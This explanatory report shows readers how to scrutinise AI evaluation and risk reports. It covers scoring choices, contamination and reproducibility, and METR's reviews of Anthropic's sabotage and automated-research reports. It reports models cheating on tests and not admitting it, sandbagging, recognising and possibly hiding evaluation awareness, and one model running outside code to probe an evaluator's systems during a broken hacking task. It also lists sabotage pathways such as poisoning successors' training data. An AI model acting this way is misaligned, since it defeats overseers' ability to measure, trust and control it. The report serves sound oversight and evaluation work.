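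Refusals complicate comparisons further. In one of its reports on an unreleased model, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35 to 90 per cent of the questions in two biology tests, but did better than the new model on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 60 of 120 questions and gets 45 of the others right, its score is 37.5 per cent if refusals count as failures and 75 per cent if they are left out. Neither figure measures its knowledge, since the questions it refused may have been harder than those it answered. A report should give both figures and the number of refusals.

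### Leaked answers, shortcuts and broken tasks

A model can also score well without having the ability being tested. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. The Decoder reports that the test environment contained each project's full history, including later changes, so the model could read the solutions. The result attracted wide attention before a developer noticed the problem.

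To check for contamination, a challenger can ask when the evaluator wrote the tasks, who has seen them, and whether the model had internet access. The evaluator can also compare the model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends. If a model solves 42 of 60 older tasks and 30 of 60 newer ones, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37. That is a reason to suspect leaked answers, though the newer tasks may be harder. OpenAI suggests testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it has worked on it. An evaluator's assurance that the model was not trained on the benchmark is weak evidence unless the evaluator has some way of knowing, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed.

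Shortcuts are now a larger problem for many agent tests, and their frequency varies widely between models. In Gray Swan's latest figures, from 25 scenarios, the share of runs with shortcuts ranges from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. These rates may not carry over to another evaluator's tasks, but they show why one correction cannot suit every model. If cheating always earned a pass and a monitor missed one cheating run in five, the score of a model that cheats as often as Astra did would still include about 0.2 percentage points of unearned success, compared with nearly 13 for one that cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. METR's adjustment of GPT-5.4's time horizon, which halved the estimate, also depended on how many shortcuts its reviewers found.

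The evaluator should therefore report how it looked for shortcuts and how many it expects to have missed. For example, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had a model read the full record of each run in its hacking tests and mark any cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on examples people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Every model it tested for cheating had attempted to cheat.

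AISI also asked the models about cheating. They did not reliably admit to it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. A model's statement that it followed the rules is therefore poor evidence that it did, and a search of its reasoning alone isn't much better. The NIST account of cheating in CAISI's tests describes a similar tool that searches old transcripts, and people confirm each case of successful cheating it reports.

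A broken task can lower a model's score and also lead the model to act outside the intended test. AISI once misconfigured a hacking exercise so that nobody could solve it, and the model under test kept looking for other ways in. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. For each task that every model failed, a challenger should ask whether a person or another program has ever solved it in the same environment, and should not accept the task's difficulty as an answer.

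### Tests that the model recognises

Some models recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently as a result. A model that sandbags underperforms on purpose, perhaps to hide an ability that would delay its release. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that a high score might cause its developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, the model still answered 99.6 per cent of questions correctly on one test where it had an incentive to score below 50 per cent.

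Apollo also read the model's reasoning, in which the model sometimes called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". In 52 per cent of the samples with an incentive to fail, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. It found none in the comparison samples, which had no such incentive. The difference suggests that the passage meant to give the model a reason to fail also revealed the test.

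A high score in those 52 per cent of samples is weak evidence of honesty, because a model that sandbags only when it believes the consequences are real would also score well. The other 48 per cent are more informative. If the model sandbagged whenever it did not suspect a test, and its reasoning revealed every suspicion, its accuracy would have fallen far below 99.6 per cent. The result rules out that combination, but it does not rule out that the model recognised the test in nearly all the samples and wrote about it in only half.

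Apollo said of GPT-5.6 Sol, in remarks quoted by Forkast, that fewer written signs of awareness could mean either that the model was less aware or that its awareness was less visible. Forkast concludes that Sol learned to hide its awareness, citing the fact that it reasons more often than its predecessor about how it will be graded. That evidence is suggestive, but Apollo left the question open. METR wrote in its report on Sol that it might become more worried about future models if they showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

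Both sandbagging and evaluation awareness have been observed in real models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed in 2025, and that in May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic have all shown that leading models can reliably tell tests from real use.

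A challenger can ask how often the model showed awareness of being tested in each condition, whether the evaluator read its full reasoning or only a summary, and what the results were in samples with no signs of awareness. An evaluator could also mix its tests with records of real work and ask the model to pick out the tests. If the model does no better than guessing, its good behaviour in the tests is stronger evidence. Readers can't properly interpret good behaviour if the report leaves out whether the model showed awareness.

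According to Apollo Research's (2026) summary, the European code of practice already requires developers to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, and to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments. Not every good result is suspect. If a model has no apparent reason to do badly on a spreadsheet test, it matters little whether it recognises the test. Recognising the test matters most when a model might expect a particular result to have consequences it would rather avoid.

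### Rerunning and rescoring

Another team can answer many of these questions without the evaluator's help if the evaluator releases enough material.

| What the evaluator releases | What another team can do | What the team still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Compare them with other published scores | How the evaluator produced them |
| All outputs, the correct answers and the scoring program | Rescore the outputs, recount them, or apply another rule | Whether the model would do the same again |
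| Also the tasks, harness, settings, budget, software versions and exact model | Rerun the test | Whether the tasks measure the ability claimed |

*SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, shows the difference between the last two rows. Anyone who runs its public scoring program on its released outputs gets exactly the published scores. But nobody can recreate the outputs exactly, because the release lacks a full record of the runs and the software versions. The release does show that only 1.15 per cent of outputs were missing overall, but one model lacked 77 of its 270 workplace chats. When *SlopBench* rescored only the scenarios that every model had completed, seven models changed places in the middle of the ranking, all within their margins of error.

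Most evaluators release less. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported, beside the main score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. Most dropped such runs without showing a count. The paper also rescored outputs that evaluators had saved, changing only the scoring rule. On MLE-Bench, a set of data science competitions, the pass rate fell from 34.2 to 13.3 per cent when the definition of a pass changed. On another benchmark, a different grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

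Researchers can also use saved outputs to answer questions that the original evaluators did not ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the released records of GAP, a project on the safe use of tools, without rerunning any tests. They found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 20.6 per cent of the responses that GAP had certified as safe.

Reruns are more expensive, and their results often differ from the originals for reasons unrelated to the model. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, and compared the results answer by answer. On one benchmark, the order of the data had changed, so the same recipe selected different questions and they could not compare any answers. On another, the official records for one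 model contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a third, about 92 per cent of the scores matched, which is consistent with the randomness in how models choose words. The average scores alone would not have separated these causes.

*dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, reports a similar exercise on competing models. It compares 18 results, all produced with the same harness, with the competitors' own figures. The median gap was about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13 because the competitors' released programs generated or processed the answers differently. One competitor's score fell from 57.9 to 44.5 per cent. Using the same settings for every model is a reasonable rule, but a developer has little incentive to find the settings that suit a rival best.

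Simple tests are easier to repeat. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on a leading model from each of eight developers, and found that none of the published scores differed significantly from its own. Seven of those scores came from the developers. Six of the seven were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference across the seven was about one point, which is within the range of chance. Even Llama 4 Maverick, whose LMArena ranking had misled readers, scored 67 per cent in Epoch's test, against the 69.8 per cent Meta had published.

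This is good evidence against widespread exaggeration on that benchmark. But Epoch's standard errors were two to three points, so it could easily have missed an exaggeration of four points. Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for a special harness to affect scores. Developers' figures for long agent tasks deserve more caution, because all the choices that moved scores by 13 or 30 points elsewhere can affect them.

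An evaluator can have good reason to withhold its tasks, because releasing them risks contamination and questions about pathogens could help an attacker. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about purpose and method while withholding such material, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The evaluator can still give the tasks to a second team in confidence and publish both teams' scores, along with the number of tasks on which they disagreed.

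## Testing the argument from results to conclusion

An evaluator can get every score right and still publish a conclusion that the scores do not support. American judges call this an analytical gap, but they have no agreed procedure for finding one. Reviewers of AI companies' risk reports have been developing such a procedure since 2025. In a written review, someone outside the project examines the argument claim by claim and records each objection so that the report's writers can answer it.

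### How a written review works

The invented group concluded that its model can repair most routine faults in business software without supervision. A reviewer starts by restating that claim precisely enough that it could be proved wrong. "Most" must mean more than half, and "without supervision" must mean that nobody checks a repair before it goes into use. This already reveals a problem, because at a pass rate of 60 per cent, four repairs in ten fail, and users will discover the failures only after the repairs are in use.

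Next the reviewer lists the evidence. Here the list is short: 342 passes in 570 runs, all on accounting and stock-control programs.

The reviewer finds which assumptions the conclusion depends on by supposing each one false and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The group assumed, for example, that a second AI model had graded the agent's explanations correctly. That model graded at most 100 of the 570 runs, so if it wrongly passed one in ten, correcting those grades would lower the score by less than two points. The group also assumed that faults in accounting programs are about as hard to repair as faults in other business software. If they are not, the results give the conclusion almost no support.

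The reviewer then asks what result would refute each important assumption. Here, a test on fifty faults from payroll and hospital systems would refute the assumption if the model repaired only a third of them. Writers who cannot name any result that would change their minds probably did not base their conclusion on the results.

Finally, the reviewer judges the conclusion separately from the argument for it. The group's claim could be true even though its argument is poor, and another laboratory might already have the missing evidence. When a true claim has a poor argument, a reviewer who gives a single verdict must either approve the argument or seem to deny the claim.

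### The 2025 pilot

METR has applied this method to a series of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or planting hidden weaknesses in code. It also made three claims about Claude Opus 4 that would count against all nine: the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

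METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives each claim three ratings, for the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the reasoning, and whether METR agrees. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but only "mostly" with the second and third general claims.

To support the second claim, Anthropic argued that a model with deceptive motives would have to plan its deception without writing the plan down, which seemed beyond a model that struggled with complex tasks. This assumes that hiding a goal is a complex task. METR thought it might not be, because a model could learn from training not to mention certain goals, much as a person can avoid a subject without planning to. This would be more likely if Anthropic had penalised the model during training for writing suspicious reasoning.

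METR had already asked about that early in the review, when it sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked whether the company could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. The questions included whether any training had aimed to reduce a relevant ability silently, whether the model had ever deliberately done badly on tests, and whether it had received negative rewards for reasoning about deception. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier checklist for GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

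Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still judged the risk low, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and experience with earlier models was reassuring.

A company that fills in a checklist has to state what it would otherwise leave unsaid, and METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so they might have noticed a false one. But several items cover only *known* reasons for concern, and a company that has not looked for any can honestly report none. Anthropic's first answer on training pressure was probably an error of this kind. METR could not publish the answers, so the public can see the questions but not which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

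METR also objected to evidence that sounded stronger than it was. Anthropic had trained some models to misbehave on purpose and reported that its auditors caught them. METR replied that the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so catching them was weak evidence that auditors would notice something rare and subtle. On two of the nine pathways, sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data, METR complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful actions. Without precautions, the models of the time might have been able to carry out those actions.

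An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, so the published review listed only nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, it had used to train Opus 4. METR had seen the underlying estimates but could not check them directly.

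These corrections improved the pilot report, but as a result readers saw a corrected argument and a review of the corrected version. The first draft would be better evidence of how carefully Anthropic reasons when nobody is checking.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case

For its next report, a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a version dated 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR published a review of each and recommended the review of the earlier version, because it showed the report as METR had first received it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

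METR worried most about Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 was aligned, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

Comparing two incomplete searches can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of misbehaviour both missed. Suppose a company finds 20 kinds and a reviewer, searching separately, finds 10, of which 8 are on the company's list. The company has then caught 80 per cent of the reviewer's findings. If it has also caught 80 per cent of all kinds, there are about 25, and since the two searches found 22 between them, about three remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if some kinds of misbehaviour are hard for everyone to find, which is very likely when a model may be hiding them.

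METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new show of ability. This record comes from outside the report. It is good evidence about ability, because many people were trying to get the most out of the model, but weaker evidence about hidden motives. Suppose a reviewer gives a model a 2 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and thinks a dangerous model would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing a visible incident by now. A few weeks without one would lower the reviewer's estimate to about 1 per cent, but would not strengthen the weak claims in the report.

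METR distinguished most sharply between a conclusion and the evidence for it in May 2026, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

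Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought it showed very little because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". According to the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the respondent had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary.

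How much one missing answer matters depends on the question. Imagine a survey that asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Nineteen say no and one doesn't reply. If the company reports 20 noes, a reader might put the share of all its researchers who would say yes at no more than 14 per cent. If the missing answer was a yes, the upper limit rises to about 22 per cent. More importantly, the survey is meant to support a claim that the model *cannot* do something, and one researcher who has seen it do the job would be better evidence than 19 who have not, so the missing answer is worth following up.

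METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it could do all the work. Even perfect survey data would not have filled this gap, because the survey did not cover this earlier speed-up.

METR therefore based its agreement on other evidence, namely its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR was open about this, and readers can check both kinds of evidence. But when a reviewer supplies the evidence for a company's conclusion, the company has little reason to argue better next time. METR could hardly have said that the risk was high when it believed otherwise, so the only penalty it could impose was to publish its criticism of the case.

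| Anthropic's report | METR on the conclusion | METR on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Agreed that the risk was very low | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak |
| Automated research (February 2026) | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate |
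| Automated research (August 2026) | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed | The public version understated the acceleration |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all four cases. The risk may have been low each time, as the absence of a catastrophe weakly suggests, but METR depends on Anthropic for access, so a reader could also suspect a habit of agreement. The third column is better evidence of METR's independence, because a reviewer who wanted only to please Anthropic would not have called the February case inadequate.

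### The August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic was setting out its reasoning in much more detail. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) presents the argument as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. The third claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment running through all of its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic gives four grounds for this: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training of the models concerned, and its alignment assessment. It says that each ground taken alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

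Four modest grounds can together make a strong case, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of hidden misalignment at one in five, and each ground is a check that a misaligned model would pass half the time and an aligned model always. If a model passes four independent checks, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. If misaligned models can pass all four in the same way, for instance by recognising tests and behaving well in them, a model that passes one will pass them all, and the chance falls only to 11 per cent. Anthropic lists among the chapter's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

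The difference matters because the conclusion depends heavily on this claim. Anthropic's sixth claim is that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If the safeguards work 60 per cent of the time, the remaining risk is about 0.6 per cent in the first case and 4.4 per cent in the second. A reviewer with little time should therefore focus on checking whether the four grounds are separate.

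Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's review of this chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. Such a review can find a bad inference but is unlikely to find a false premise, because the reviewers have nothing to compare the report with.

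METR could compare the chapter on automated research with extensive internal data, which it was studying for its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the risk becomes high.

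In the same review, METR criticised the public version for understating the acceleration. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, but Anthropic had told the public only that the factor was below 2. Brinsa recounts METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are true of 1.97, but a reader who saw only the second would picture a figure noticeably below 2 and have no reason to ask how sure Anthropic was.

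Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted by thezvi. She wrote that, based on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. The disagreement between "plausible" and "already" is partly about the evidence and partly about how to read the policy, and a loosely worded threshold lets the company decide when it has been reached.

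Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research and its rules on redaction and review in the August report. After METR's November reviews, Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its safety policy, according to the statement in ETV Bharat.

### Reports that leave the argument out

METR could test these reports claim by claim because Anthropic had written down its reasoning. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices closely, argued on the forum LessWrong that companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims, because the companies published results and a reassuring conclusion but rarely explained how the results led to the conclusion. He also thought the companies were not working hard enough to draw out what their models could do.

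One of his examples was OpenAI's system card for o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. Yet o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported. Stein-Perlman pointed out that these results did not rule out a dangerous ability, and if anything suggested one. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise or what result would have changed its conclusion.

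Developers can fairly reply that a written test of knowledge is informative mainly when a model fails it. A model that does badly probably cannot help much with a weapon, but one that does well may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The developer's conclusion could therefore be right even if the model scored well. But if so, the published tests could not have supported that conclusion, and the developer must have relied on something else and should say what it was.

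A developer might also reply that explaining exactly where the danger begins would help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold the questions, and perhaps the thresholds, but not to withhold which tests mattered most.

Later reports partly answered Stein-Perlman's criticism. Anthropic's pilot and its August 2026 report both set out an argument with separate claims, which he had found missing. But when METR reviewed the pilot, it still asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if the result had been different. METR found the argument in the February 2026 report inadequate. Readers were still better off than with the o3 card, because METR could identify where the argument failed.

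Writing down objections is also easier than acting on them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that the August report essentially concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Stein-Perlman's complaints were mainly about biology and hacking, whereas METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research. thezvi notes that Anthropic left hacking out of its core threats.

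A developer can also avoid the problem by conceding that the model has the ability and relying on safeguards, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5 and known chemical and biological weapons. Nobody then has to prove from test scores that the model is harmless, but the developer must argue separately that the safeguards work.

### Questioning, rival teams and dissent

A written review works best on what the company has already written. To find what the company left out, a reviewer can question the people who did the work. Live questioning lets the reviewer follow up a vague answer at once, and an employee may mention something that nobody thought to record. But it favours confident speakers, as Levy warned about experts in debate, and it leaves a poorer record than a written review does.

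METR tried both interviews and follow-up questions in 2025. It wanted private interviews with Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, who contradicted nothing important. The correction about training pressure came from a follow-up question, which led Anthropic to check its own records. One interview is far too few to compare the methods fairly, but some questions need an investigation that no employee can do on the spot.

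Having rival teams analyse the same data shows how much a conclusion depends on the analyst, as when Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's time horizons. This method cannot catch errors in the shared data. It is also expensive, and each extra team needs access to material that a company may be reluctant to show to even one team.

The teams also have to work independently. Anthropic published its 2025 pilot with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR saw a draft of the internal review near the start of its work. This probably saved time and may have improved METR's questions, but it makes agreement between the two reviews weaker evidence than if neither team had seen the other's work.

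Publishing dissent takes the least effort of the ways to test a report's argument. In its November assessment, METR attributed its main conclusion to most of the project's staff, so readers know that somebody disagreed. Readers would learn more if the report also gave the dissenters' estimates and a sentence on their reasons. If one of eight researchers thinks the true figure is 1.3 because she distrusts a particular benchmark, readers can look into that benchmark. The weakness of this method is that employees have to disagree with their colleagues in public, and a report with no dissent may come from a team that discourages it.

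The three methods can be combined with a written review, but each still depends on the company's cooperation. A developer that wanted to game the 2025 process could have answered the checklist without investigating, encouraged only loyal employees to volunteer, and supplied computing estimates knowing that METR could not check them. METR's staff have not claimed that such exercises would prevent this. Lucas Sato of METR defended OpenAI's right to check METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication partly by saying that the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". METR likewise wrote that it had not designed its early 2026 pilot with four companies to provide robust accountability. These reviews can catch a careless developer, as they did more than once, but a reader should not count on them to detect deliberate deception.

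### Questions to put to any report

Readers can ask most of these questions without technical training or special access. If the writers leave one unanswered, their conclusion may still be right, but the reader has to trust them on that point.

1. What exactly do the writers conclude, about which version of the system, used by whom and over what period?
2. Which of their statements could somebody check against a record, and which depend on judgement?
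3. Which result would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently?
4. What has to be true for the tests to bear on the conclusion, and has anybody tested that?
5. If several pieces of evidence support the conclusion, could one fault undermine them all?
6. If the claim is that the system cannot do something, how hard did the evaluators try to make it succeed?
7. What happened to the missing answers, failed runs and discarded tasks?
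8. How close is the figure to the threshold that matters, and would a reader know that from the wording?
9. Do the limitations the writers admit make their conclusion any less confident?
10. Who chose and paid the evaluator, and who decides whether it will be invited back?
11. What could the developer remove, delay or veto, and would the missing material change the conclusion?
12. If an outside reviewer agreed, was it because of the evidence in the report or because of evidence from somewhere else?
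13. What did the writers change after the review, and can readers see the earlier version?
14. If the conclusion is wrong, what would people expect to see, and by when?
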